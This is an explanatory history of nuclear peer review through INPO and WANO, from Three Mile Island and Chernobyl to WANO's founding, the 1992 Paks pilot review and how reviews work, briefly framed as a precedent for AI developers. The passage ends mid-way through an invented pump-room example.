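# The World Association of Nuclear Operators and international peer review among rival operators, from Chernobyl to AI developers

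## Nuclear operators, their regulators and the American model of peer review

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a membership body through which the companies and state bodies that run nuclear power plants inspect one another's plants across national borders. They founded it in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. Its main tool is peer review, a method that began in the United States ten years before WANO. Engineers and managers from several plants visit another, watch how their counterparts work, and judge what they see against the industry's best practice, which is usually a higher standard than the law requires. WANO keeps the findings confidential and cannot close a plant or fine its operator. Some of its members compete for business, and some belong to governments that are hostile to each other. The companies that build the most capable AI models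 are also rivals under different governments, and WANO's history is one of the few long records of what mutual inspection can achieve among such rivals.

### Who runs reactors and who regulates them

About 450 power reactors operate in 31 countries, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. The operator is the company or state body that runs a plant and is responsible for its safety. In the United States most operators are utilities with private shareholders. Eskom in South Africa, the Comisión Federal de Electricidad in Mexico and the large Chinese operators belong to the state. In the Soviet Union, government ministries ran the plants. An operator may have several stations (plant sites), each with one or more units (reactors).

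Each of these countries also has a national regulator, a public agency that licenses plants, writes safety rules, inspects for breaches and can order a shutdown. The American regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which takes its powers mainly from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Those powers don't extend abroad because the act doesn't. American and Ukrainian inspectors, for example, have no right to enter control rooms in each other's countries. Wind, however, can carry fallout over any border within days.

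### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open on Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. Part of the reactor core melted, but little radioactivity got out. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the crew made the same mistake but caught it in time. Nobody had made sure that the crew in Pennsylvania knew about the Ohio incident.

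President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, called for strict government standards and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The second accident, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On 26 April 1986 the staff of Unit 4 had disabled safety systems for a test when the reactor's power surged. Explosions tore the building open, and a fire that burned for about ten days spread fallout over much of Europe. The reactor's design was unstable at low power, and its designers had not properly explained this flaw to the staff. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* points out that human error and faulty procedures were major factors in both disasters. An experienced visitor from another plant can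 see such problems.

These accidents also harmed operators elsewhere, because voters and governments tend to judge nuclear power as a whole. The clearest case is the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Germany then phased out its own reactors and an expected American revival stalled, as *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) recounts, although no German or American utility had any part in running Fukushima. The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes this predicament. A well-run utility has a selfish reason to worry about the worst-run one, and INPO's founders relied on that self-interest.

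### How INPO reviews and grades a station

INPO is a non-profit company in Atlanta. Every organisation with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously, and it now has 22 members. Their dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives make up its board. These figures come from INPO's own chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The most detailed outside description is in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, whose members wanted to know whether oil companies could copy the nuclear industry.

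An INPO inspection at that time took a team of about 20 people five to six weeks. A third of the team were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other plants for that one inspection. Those temporary members could not work for the utility under inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the station, two weeks on site and a week writing its report, and perhaps one more week going over the results with INPO's president.

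The inspectors watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies and, where the timing allows, a real start-up or shutdown. They look at maintenance, engineering and training, and at whether the staff correct problems they already know about. INPO discourages box-ticking and does not write its reports as checklists. Where performance falls short of INPO's standard, the team records an "area for improvement" and its causes. The station replies with a plan, and INPO checks whether the plan worked. In 2010 each station had a major inspection every two years. Now a full review, which also counts as a WANO review, alternates with a visit by a team whose size depends on the station's recent performance.

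INPO then gives each station a single grade, from 1 (best) to 5. The World Nuclear Association describes four levels, but INPO's own chapter describes five. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of the grades were 1s, 40 to 50 per cent were 2s, and 10 to 15 per cent were 3s or 4s. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

The public never learns the grades, but the heads of the other utilities do, and their opinion matters most to a chief executive. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO's president met privately with the heads of all 26 utilities, at a conference held most Novembers, and revealed the grade of every site. A chief executive with a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and others might offer to lend staff to the weak station. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the stations with a 1, an honour that one former chief nuclear officer likened to an Academy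 Award.

Besides avoiding embarrassment, American operators have a financial reason to earn good INPO grades. They insure against damage to their own plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which charges less for stations with good grades. In 2010 NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies; INPO now makes copies of its evaluation reports available to them. NEIL also requires its policyholders to be active members of INPO or to show that they have equivalent oversight. When the commission wrote, no utility had ever tried to rely on equivalent oversight instead of membership, and the commission expected NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending the coverage of any that did.

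If a member still does not fix a problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board of directors. INPO can also call the utility before INPO's own board, where the other chief executives sit. The last step is suspension of membership. INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but it has persuaded companies to act. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010) reports testimony by James Ellis, then INPO's president, that during its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them.

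The case that established INPO's reputation also shows how much it relied on the regulator. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom station, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent more inspectors and letters and met the company's managers, but private pressure alone failed for more than two years. In 1987 the NRC, prompted by these concerns, ordered the plant to shut. When the company submitted a recovery plan, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs. The judgement of the company's peers carried great weight once the plant was closed and the company needed permission to reopen it.

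INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that plant staff will not speak frankly if their words may end up in a newspaper or a courtroom. Members may not pass reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage. But if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility does not report it, INPO takes responsibility for making sure the NRC is told.

### What made this possible

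The World Nuclear Association says INPO's sanctions are tighter than WANO's because INPO works in one country, with one regulator and one legal system. Nobody can run an American commercial reactor without a licence, so INPO knows who all the operators are and can set its standards above the legal minimum they share. A single mutual insurer can charge operators according to their grades, and a chief executive who ignores INPO knows that the NRC may step in. INPO could also draw on the safety culture of the US Navy, which had run nuclear submarines since the 1950s.

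The oil spill commission identified further conditions when it considered whether the model would suit the oil industry. In 2010 American nuclear plants occupied 66 fixed sites and used a small number of well-known designs. Oil companies moved their rigs from place to place, used more varied technology, and feared that inspectors from rival firms would see trade secrets or that cooperation would expose them to antitrust claims. The commission still recommended a similar institute for the oil industry, but only as a supplement to government oversight. It pointed to a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission left big investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis.

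INPO passes its guidance and event reports to WANO, but according to its chapter in the NRC report, increasingly complex American export controls have in recent years reduced what it can share.

### The record, and who gets the credit

Ellis told the oil spill commission in August 2010 that a typical American reactor in the early 1980s had a capacity factor of 63 per cent, meaning it produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year. It also shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010, he said, the typical capacity factor was 91 per cent, the typical number of automatic shutdowns was zero, and workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level.

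This is INPO's own account of its success. The improvement is large, but INPO's share of it is hard to measure because every American operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Three Mile Island also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* stresses. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, the NEI, the industry's lobby group, gives part of the credit for later gains to the NRC, which began to concentrate its rules on the largest risks. In INPO's favour, Camacho cites a 1998 MIT modelling study that linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But operators earn more when their reactors run without interruption, so part of the gain might have come without any inspections.

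The reviews did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to its thin inner lining. Both NRC and INPO inspectors had visited the plant during the years when the damage was building up. INPO started special reviews for this kind of corrosion in 2003. The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times criticised both bodies for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them.

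The regulator remains confident in INPO despite this. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Using INPO's record this way is risky, because that record comes from decades in which both bodies were inspecting.

### New reactor companies in 2026

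INPO developed among utilities with large, conventional reactors. Dozens of newer companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, now want to build small or unconventional ones and are less sure that they need INPO. In April 2026 Camacho asked the nine companies in a US Department of Energy programme for test reactors about their plans. Only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, a looser arrangement than membership. Oklo hoped to join that programme, perhaps within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was "too early" to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small commercial reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy said membership was possible but made no commitment, and the other four gave no answer.

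Trade secrets are part of the difficulty. Jeff Place, who leads INPO's work with the industry, said in an interview with Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that developers understandably want to protect their designs, and that INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements so that they could talk. By April it had signed them with seven companies outside the supplier programme. Place gives the newcomers the same argument that was made in 1979, that a serious event at any plant, including theirs, would hurt everyone.

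Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics and Aalo had each achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in a test reactor by 4 July, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC* (2026). They did so under the Department of Energy's authority, without an NRC licence. Place had said in January that INPO's role with such reactors was unclear.

TerraPower, the first of the new companies to become a full member of INPO, took the ordinary route through NRC licensing. It received a construction permit for a commercial plant in Wyoming in March 2026, and INPO admitted it in July, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). A company on that route must satisfy the NRC's rule on staff training, which American utilities do through programmes that INPO helps to accredit. This is only one case, but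 it fits the older pattern, in which operators shared a fear of accidents and also had a regulator and an insurer that made it difficult to stay outside INPO.

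## Founding an association across the Cold War divide, 1986 to 1991

Chernobyl gave nuclear operators everywhere a reason to worry about one another's safety, as Three Mile Island had done for American utilities. But no regulator or insurer had power over all of them, and the plants that most alarmed Western operators were in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The operators negotiated for three years before they created a worldwide counterpart to INPO.

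### From Vienna to Paris

Lord Marshall, the physicist who chaired Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), at first treated Chernobyl as a Soviet problem. Five days after the explosion he told industry executives and members of Parliament that Britain could never have licensed such a reactor and that the West had nothing like it. By the end of May 1986 he had conceded that the accident had nonetheless badly shaken public confidence in nuclear power, according to Fishlock and Roberts (2019), in *Walter C. Marshall*.

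In August 1986 Marshall led the British delegation to a conference in Vienna. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, had called it to hear the Soviet analysis of the accident. Valery Legasov, the head of the Soviet delegation, showed colour film of the burning core, admitted several crucial weaknesses in the reactor's design and asked the West for help. Marshall then took a leading part in helping the Soviet government modify its other RBMK reactors, the type used at Chernobyl, and change how their crews ran them.

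Nuclear agencies and other bodies had been discussing how to share safety information since July 1986, according to a WANO chronology in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The push for a permanent organisation came from the utilities. In a September 1990 speech, held in the IAEA's conference records, Marshall said that American utilities were the first to see that the world needed something like INPO. Électricité de France (EDF), the French state utility, soon agreed, as did other European utilities, and the rest of the world followed. Bill Lee, president of Duke Power, was one of the leading Americans.

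INPO had foreign participants, but it was an American company with American chief executives on its board. A Soviet ministry could hardly have submitted its plants to such a body, so the founders needed a new one with no host country.

In October 1987 utility executives met in Paris to discuss forming an international safety organisation. Zack Pate, who ran INPO at the time and later became WANO's chairman, recalled at the NRC's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002) that top executives from 29 countries came and virtually all of them committed to forming one. The Soviet operators were among those who agreed that it was necessary. The executives appointed a steering committee, which first met in London in December, with Marshall in the chair, and chose the name World Association of Nuclear Operators. WANO's founders drafted its charter the following year.

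The association's founders were fortunate in their timing, because American and Soviet officials were negotiating over reactor safety in the same period. The NRC's *Melting Ice* describes how much suspicion those talks aroused in Washington, where some officials thought they were a trap. At one meeting between agencies, a military officer stood on a chair to tell the negotiators that they were ruining their grandchildren's lives. But President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an agreement in December 1987, the month Marshall's committee first met, and their governments signed one four months later.

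The agreement set up ten working groups, including one on reactor operations, but American regulators did not want to run all of the contact themselves. In a 1989 letter about a new round of exchanges, the NRC wrote that it would like the main exchange on operational safety to be between American industry representatives, such as INPO or utility officials, and the people responsible for running Soviet plants. So the operators had at least tacit permission from both governments. It is hard to imagine WANO starting in 1983, when relations were far worse, however much the utilities wanted it.

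### What each side wanted, and what they left out

Western operators wanted to prevent another accident that would turn voters in their own countries against nuclear power. Marshall told the founding meeting that everyone agreed public confidence would not survive a second Chernobyl. In his 1990 speech he said the members were bound together by the fear that one of them would let the others down through a management error. In effect, he was politely telling Soviet operators that Western companies had a stake in how Soviet plants were run. He was also warning Western companies against complacency, since good technology and detailed regulation had not prevented Three Mile Island.

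Soviet operators stood to gain more from WANO than Western operators did, but they also risked more. Marshall said that scientists, designers, regulators and governments from East and West had met often before 1989, but the people who ran the plants rarely had. A Soviet plant manager or chief engineer would not normally have expected ever to see inside a Western plant. WANO offered them that chance, along with the kind of practical help Legasov had asked for in Vienna. In return, they had to let foreigners into their plants and tell them about their own mistakes, only three years after the Soviet government had been slow to tell neighbouring countries about Chernobyl.

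Governments, meanwhile, had not agreed on whether international safety standards should be compulsory. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), a report by the investigative arm of the US Congress, found that some IAEA member states supported compulsory standards, while others, including the United States, thought they would infringe national sovereignty. The operators could avoid this dispute because they were not asking any state to give up authority.

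They kept WANO's task narrow for the same reason. WANO does not regulate, lobby or advise governments. Marshall told the IAEA conference that WANO was not an organisation of governments, researchers, designers or regulators, and was concerned only with the safe operation of plants. When a member of the British Parliament asked which officials had represented the Department of Energy at the launch, the minister, Michael Spicer, replied that none had. He described WANO as independent of government (Hansard, 1989).

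This independence was more limited in Moscow than in London, because Marshall's co-host at the founding meeting, Nikolai Lukonin, was the Soviet minister of atomic energy, and his ministry ran nuclear power stations. A foreword by WANO's present chairman and president to the World Nuclear Power Museum's *First Chairman* (2024) lists Lukonin, Marshall and Lee among the initiators. The founders also supported nuclear power. Marshall closed his 1990 speech by saying he hoped WANO would help it return worldwide.

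Reactor design was a more serious omission. Marshall argued that operators, not governments, regulators or designers, determined whether an accident happened. This is hard to reconcile with what Legasov had admitted in Vienna about the RBMK. It did make agreement easier, since nobody had to defend a national reactor industry in front of foreign competitors. But the GAO counted 40 older reactors in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe that lacked basic safety features. Many lacked an adequate emergency cooling system or a structure to contain a release of radiation. Better management could make an accident at these plants less likely, but they would still lack this equipment.

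The founders were also political rivals more than commercial ones. Many of the utilities had a monopoly in their territory, as the CEGB had in England and Wales, and a British utility lost no customers by showing a Soviet or Japanese one how it organised maintenance. Electricity markets opened up in the 1990s, and in 1998 Nuclear Engineering International asked Vince Madden, the director of WANO's London office, whether competition was making members less willing to share. Madden said he had seen no sign of it so far, and pointed out that all members had agreed to show one another the performance figures of their individual plants. He had an interest in defending WANO, but that agreement is concrete evidence. By then, though, the members had been cooperating for nine years, and WANO's founding does not show that companies competing directly for the same customers would have agreed to start.

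### The Moscow meeting and the charter

The operators met in Moscow on 15 May 1989 to sign the charter. "We have needed accidents to persuade us of the necessity of it," Marshall told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. Briefing*.

Accounts differ on how many bodies signed. The newspaper's figure came from the organisers, who said that nearly all of the 150 authorities operating nuclear plants in 31 countries had gathered. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) left out the "nearly all" and reported 150. WANO's chronology gives 144 companies, and Fishlock and Roberts give 139 signatories. These figures are compatible if about 150 bodies were eligible and a few did not sign. Latecomers may explain the gap between 139 and 144, since the GAO also found that WANO represented 144 operators in 1991. The GAO put the number of countries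 at 29, compared with 31 in the press. The difference could be China and Romania, which did not join in Moscow, although neither had a plant in operation yet.

In September 1990 Marshall said that every utility then operating a nuclear plant was a full member, and that he expected the Chinese and Romanian utilities to join before they started their first reactors. This coverage matters more than the exact number of members, because the absence of one large operator would have left the others exposed to its mistakes.

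The charter set out members' individual and collective obligations to each other. The central one was to provide information as well as receive it. Without this rule, an operator could easily have read about everyone else's faults and kept quiet about its own. American utilities had seen the danger of this in 1979, when Three Mile Island's operators had not been told about a stuck valve at another plant before their own accident. WANO members had to report any incident to the others immediately, fully and frankly. To make this acceptable, every member promised to keep the reports confidential and, in particular, away from the press.

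No court or regulator could enforce any of this. Fishlock and Roberts call peer pressure the secret of WANO, since no member could risk being accused of breaking the spirit of the club. Marshall also called it "a kind of club", in which experienced operators helped those who needed it. In 1990 he said that members had hesitated briefly over event reports but that the system was now working well. This was optimistic, since eight years later members were sending in about 150 reports a year from more than 430 reactors, or roughly one for every three reactors. Some plants may have had little to report, but embarrassment is a likelier reason for much of the underreporting, and WANO, as a club, had few ways of dealing with it.

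The founders registered WANO as a British company in May 1989. On 6 June Marshall and Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, signed a memorandum in Vienna. According to Hansard, it provided for the open exchange of technical reports and reviews of operating experience. The two bodies needed such an agreement because the IAEA was already sending its own safety teams to plants when governments invited them.

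### Four centres and a small London office

WANO did most of its work through four regional centres, in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. A fifth office, in London, coordinated them. The members elected a president, an honorary post, while a governing board elected the chairman. Pate told the NRC in 2002 that each regional centre supplied three members of that board and had its own governing board.

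Equal representation protected the countries with fewer reactors. In June 1991, by the GAO's count, the United States had 111 of the world's 412 operating reactors and the Soviet Union had 42. If board votes had been proportional to reactors, the United States alone would have held more than a quarter of them. Instead, each centre had three seats, so the Moscow group had as many as the group that included the United States and Canada.

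A Soviet or Hungarian operator could also deal mostly with a centre in Moscow, where the staff knew its type of reactor and worked in Russian. Pate thought the regional arrangement had proved invaluable for overcoming barriers of language and culture. It probably helped politically as well, because a plant manager in 1989 could take part in a worldwide safety programme without answering to an office in the West.

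Members could join a centre other than the nearest one, and in the early years their choice usually followed reactor technology, so a manager with a problem could find colleagues who had seen the same equipment. Romania chose Atlanta because its plant used Canadian technology and Canada belonged there. Slovenia also chose Atlanta, having bought its reactor from the American company Westinghouse. The Chinese operator at Daya Bay, which had French reactors, joined both Paris and Tokyo. Every member of the Moscow centre ran or planned to run Russian-designed reactors. Operators have since changed centres for other reasons, including war.

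WANO's members were operators rather than states, so it could reach places that governments could not. Taiwan, which had six reactors in 1991, could not receive an IAEA safety review because it was not a member of the agency, but its utility could join WANO. India and Pakistan had fought three wars, yet their operators belonged to the same two centres, Atlanta and Tokyo. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, noted in 2002 that WANO had stayed in touch with India's nuclear programme during years when his own agency had no contact with it. By then the head of the Indian operator chaired the Tokyo centre's board.

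WANO also avoided judging whether a country ought to have nuclear power. Iran's operator became a member in March 2002 while it was building its first plant, at Bushehr. Pate told the commissioners that WANO had no influence on the decision to build. WANO's policy was to help anyone planning to run a reactor for public electricity supply, rather than a weapons plant, to run it safely.

This loose structure gave the London office little authority over the regions, and nobody there could make four centres with separate boards work to the same standard. Pate chaired WANO from Atlanta, and his successor was about to do so from Japan. In 2002, 13 years after its founding, WANO was upgrading the post of London director to managing director, so that the holder could challenge the regions as well as support them. A stronger headquarters would have been more useful from the start, but it would also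 have raised the question of who controlled it, and in 1989 that might have kept some members away.

### Visits before inspections

WANO began with exchange visits between Eastern and Western plants. Marshall set a target for every nuclear plant in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to take part in at least one before the members' next general meeting, in Atlanta in April 1991. He wanted station managers and chief engineers to go because they had the most influence on safety at their plants and could copy what they saw. He also insisted that Western staff visit the East, because he did not think cooperation would last if information flowed only one way.

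Zaporozhe, in Soviet Ukraine, was paired early on with Lee's company, Duke Power. After a first exchange of two weeks, they agreed to repeat it for three months and to choose the topics in advance. Marshall was pleased that they had done this without prompting from him or WANO's offices. The exchange was turning into technical assistance.

*The Hatch-Smolensk exchange* describes a slightly later example, from the summer of 1992. Georgia Power's Hatch plant had two boiling-water reactors, while the Smolensk station, 350 kilometres west of Moscow, had three RBMKs. The American team included the managers of operations, engineering support, training, and radiation protection and chemistry, and a manager from maintenance support. Although the two sites had little equipment in common, each of these managers had a counterpart at Smolensk with much the same job. A representative of WANO's Atlanta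 centre travelled with the team.

WANO's programmes did not at first include peer reviews, the method INPO was known for. WANO had no agreed standard for judging plants yet, and many of its members had never let a foreign operator into their plants. Exchange visits were much easier to accept because the host did not have to accept a verdict, and the two sides took turns visiting, so neither had to admit that it was the weaker one. Visitors could also see that the other side's engineers were competent and had familiar problems, which must have made it easier to accept criticism from them later.

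The IAEA's experience suggests why a gentler start made sense. Its operational safety reviews, which began in 1982, were confidential and advisory, but a government had to request one and could choose which reactor to show. By September 1991 the reviews had covered 61 reactors, about 15 per cent of the world's total, but none of the 16 RBMKs operating in the Soviet Union.

WANO eventually reached the plants, but it is less clear whether it met Marshall's deadline. By the mid-1990s every nuclear plant in Eastern Europe had sent a manager or chief engineer to a Western plant and received visitors in return. By 1998 plants were arranging most exchanges themselves and WANO was putting less effort into organising them.

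Nobody measured what the visits did for safety, and the praise for them comes mostly from people who ran the programme. The visits left no common record of weaknesses, and no one returned to check whether a plant had changed anything. The best evidence for their value is the goodwill that followed. Marshall lost his post in the British electricity industry at the end of 1989, in a dispute over privatisation that The Independent's *Obituary* describes as a humiliation for him. Lee then proposed making him WANO's executive chairman, and he spent much of the early 1990s travelling to members' plants. When he gave up the chair in 1993, members from the former Eastern bloc persuaded WANO to keep him as an ambassador. They probably would not have done so if they had seen the exchanges as Western supervision.

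In April 1990 the governing board approved a second modest programme, in which all plants reported the same set of performance figures to a central database. About 350 reactors supplied data for that year. According to Pate, managers of plants in the bottom half worked hard to move up and sought out better performers on their own initiative. The figures let them compare their plants with others before they had agreed to any inspections.

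### The complaint that WANO was too American

The founders gave no country control of the board, but they borrowed most of their methods from the United States. WANO put its Atlanta centre in the same building as the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the two shared many services. American utilities took part in WANO largely through INPO and received credit for INPO's inspections. When WANO began peer reviews, it modelled them closely on INPO's.

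Some members resented this. In 1997 WANO's chairman, Rémy Carle of EDF, started an internal review, and two former governors, Ray Hall and Bob Franklin, interviewed nearly 200 members, governors and staff. Critics said WANO was rather remote from its members, and some found its approach too American. Pate, who had become chairman by the time the results came in, replied that this perhaps reflected WANO's early reliance on INPO, and that it now made every effort to be truly international and to respect different ways of doing things.

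Pate was awkwardly placed to give that answer because he had still been INPO's chief executive when he became chairman of WANO, and he held both posts for ten months. In 2002 another former INPO manager would also become managing director in London. But the chair had passed from a British executive to a French one before it reached Pate, and it went next to Hajimu Maeda of Kansai Electric in Japan. Interviewees also strongly supported keeping the regional centres. Members complained about style and influence, but none of the countries that had signed in Moscow had left over it.

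## The first review at Paks in 1992 and how a peer review works

In February 1992 an international team of operators reviewed Paks, Hungary's only nuclear power station, and delivered WANO's first verdict on a plant. WANO's early exchange visits had ended without a verdict on either plant involved. Paks was the first of eight pilot reviews, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and by 1994 WANO had turned the pilots into a regular programme. The basic method has changed little since then, but WANO has made the reviews obligatory, rewritten the standards behind them and, in the past few years, begun to keep in closer touch with plants between reviews.

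### A Soviet-designed plant that was used to inspectors

Paks has four Soviet-designed pressurised-water reactors, which started up between 1982 and 1987. The Soviet Union had dissolved about two months before WANO's team arrived. If INPO's method could produce useful findings there, it could probably work on both sides of the East-West divide that WANO's founders had tried to bridge.

Paks was also a fairly safe choice, because outside experts had already reviewed it several times. According to the Republic of Hungary's *National Report* (1998), experts chosen by the Soviet supplier came every year from 1984 to 1987, but the plant's staff soon decided that these reviews were not good enough. In 1988 Hungary became the first country in Comecon, the Soviet-led trading bloc, to ask for an IAEA safety review. That review showed that Western plants worked from much more detailed written rules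 and left far less to individual judgement. By the time WANO came, experts from four countries and the Finnish company IVO had also examined the plant.

The managers at Paks had been asking for outside criticism for years, and their reactors had run well. The pilot could test the method on an unfamiliar reactor, but because the host was willing, it could not show how a reluctant one would behave.

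The review took 156 person-days, which would fit a team of 13 working for 12 days. Earlier reviews by the Soviet supplier's experts had taken about 20 person-days each. WANO's team praised the plant's performance figures, the professionalism of its control-room staff, its training and its housekeeping. It was less happy with the use of written procedures, the tagging of out-of-service equipment and the handover between shifts. It also found overloaded electrical cable trays and thought the plant could make better use of lessons from elsewhere. Most of these findings concern working habits, which an experienced operator from another plant is well placed to judge. A smaller team returned in 1995 to check on progress.

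The review did not settle whether the reactors' design was safe enough. That same year the Hungarian Atomic Energy Commission began a separate study of the plant against the standards of the 1990s. The study concluded that Paks could operate safely, but it also fed into an official review that led to a list of 23 major improvements, including better protection against earthquakes and a new reactor protection system. Visiting managers could not have produced that list by watching people work for a fortnight. WANO's reviewers still do not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it, although since Fukushima they have checked whether plants look after the design features that safety depends on, as WANO explained in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

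### Choosing and preparing the team

*Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) is the fullest outside account of the procedure. It was written for a European Union project on how nuclear organisations learn, and draws on WANO's documents and two rounds of discussions with its staff in Paris. The most detailed public source on current practice is WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guideline for the managers of new plants. It covers units that are about to start up, but reviewers follow the same principles at running plants.

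A review begins with a request from the host. In the early years, a plant could choose not to ask. Members now have to host reviews, so the request is a formality. For a new unit, the company's chief executive writes to the director of its WANO regional centre 18 to 24 months in advance. WANO treats the station manager as the customer because it cannot order anyone to fix anything and needs the manager to want the results.

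In 2003 a typical team had a leader, a deputy and two reviewers for each area of the plant's work. Every review covered at least six areas, and a full one covered ten:

- organisation and administration
- operations
- maintenance
- engineering
- radiological protection
- the use of operating experience
- chemistry
- training
- fire protection
- emergency preparedness

That works out at 14 to 22 people, though teams can be smaller. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 12 experts covered 12 areas in two weeks at a more recent review of Russia's Novovoronezh station. The 2025 guideline keeps most of the older areas and adds a few, such as managing severe accidents and controlling the positions of valves and switches.

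Some of the reviewers are WANO staff, who usually serve for five years or less, and the rest come from other plants. WANO covers only the visiting reviewers' direct costs, so each review depends on other operators being willing to lend good people for several weeks. In return, the visitors bring ideas home, and Tom Mitchell, WANO's chairman from 2019 to 2025, said in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* that many members see the visits as a crucial way to develop their staff.

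A peer reviewer, such as a maintenance manager who has struggled with the same kind of pump, can tell a sensible shortcut from a dangerous one and may already have tried the solution the host is proposing. But people who have all spent their careers in the same industry may share its blind spots. Wahlström and colleagues suggested that WANO occasionally add a reviewer from an airline, a chemical company or a hospital.

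Before the visit, the host sends the team a package of documents. At a new unit, it must arrive at least a month ahead, in English, and it includes organisation charts, a description of the main safety systems, performance figures and the plant's assessment of its own weaknesses in every area. This self-assessment was optional in 2003. The team leader spends two to four days at the station explaining the method, and each reviewer speaks by phone with a "counterpart", the most senior manager in the area under review.

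The team then trains together, for about a week in the 2003 version. Its members practise the method, get to know one another and study WANO's event reports to learn what to look for. They also compare the documents with WANO's standards, so they arrive with a list of possible problems to check.

### The written standard

Those standards are called the Performance Objectives and Criteria. Reviewers in 2003 used the 1999 edition. WANO published new editions in 2013 and 2019, and its centres were to use the 2019 edition in full from July 2020, according to WANO's *Key initiatives for 2020*.

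WANO's *Performance Objectives Factsheet* (2023) lists 50 objectives. Seven apply to a company's headquarters, which WANO reviews separately, and the other 43 apply to stations. They cover subjects such as cooling-water chemistry, fuel handling, leaders' behaviour and the response to a severe accident. Each objective describes the result that a good programme should achieve. Under the objective on operating experience, for example, a plant should share lessons from its own events and those of others, and use them to prevent new ones.

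Each objective has more detailed criteria, but a plant doesn't have to meet all of them to be excellent in that area. The factsheet omits the criteria, so the public can see what WANO is aiming for but not how reviewers measure it.

WANO reviewers usually have to persuade their colleagues, and then the host, that what they saw falls short of good practice and that the difference matters, whereas a government inspector can point to a rule the plant has broken. Reviewers spend much of their time on site making this case.

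### Two weeks on site

During the first week the reviewers work mostly in their own areas. They interview staff and read records, but spend much of their time in the plant, watching people work. Some watch an operating crew deal with a simulated emergency. Every day the team meets to compare notes, and each reviewer goes through the latest observations with his or her counterpart, who can correct the facts.

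The host also lends the team one of its senior people, who attends the team's meetings as a full member. This representative explains how the station works and is supposed to challenge the team's conclusions "without defensiveness", in the words of WANO's guideline. After the review, he or she helps the station act on the findings.

On the weekend between the two weeks, the team decides which problems affect several areas and need a joint investigation. In the second week, reviewers look for causes by asking whether the managers know about a problem, why they have not fixed it, and what that suggests about how seriously the station takes safety. If two weeks are not enough to get an accurate picture of a new unit, the team may stay longer or come back.

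### One observation, from the pump room to the report

The plant, the people and the events in this example are invented, to illustrate how an observation becomes a finding. The rules are WANO's.

A maintenance manager from abroad watches two technicians return a standby cooling pump to service. Their procedure requires a second person to go to the outlet valve and check independently that it is open. The valve is open, but the second technician signs for the check without going to look.

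The reviewer writes this down factually, without opinions or names. WANO tells plants not to discipline anyone based on an observation note, because workers who feared for their jobs would stop talking to reviewers. It also regards one person's behaviour as a likely sign of how the whole group works and what its managers tolerate.

At the daily meeting her colleagues ask "so what?", as they do about every observation. She answers that the valve was open, but if it had been shut, the pump could not have delivered water in an emergency, and nobody would have known until the next test. If she had seen only an untidy signature that could not affect safety, the matter would probably have ended there.

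By the weekend, the operations reviewer has also seen a control-room crew skip a similar check. Another reviewer has found two event reports from the past year in which staff discovered valves in the wrong position. A third has noted that a worker made a check by camera instead of in person. The team groups all these observations under one heading and looks for a common cause.

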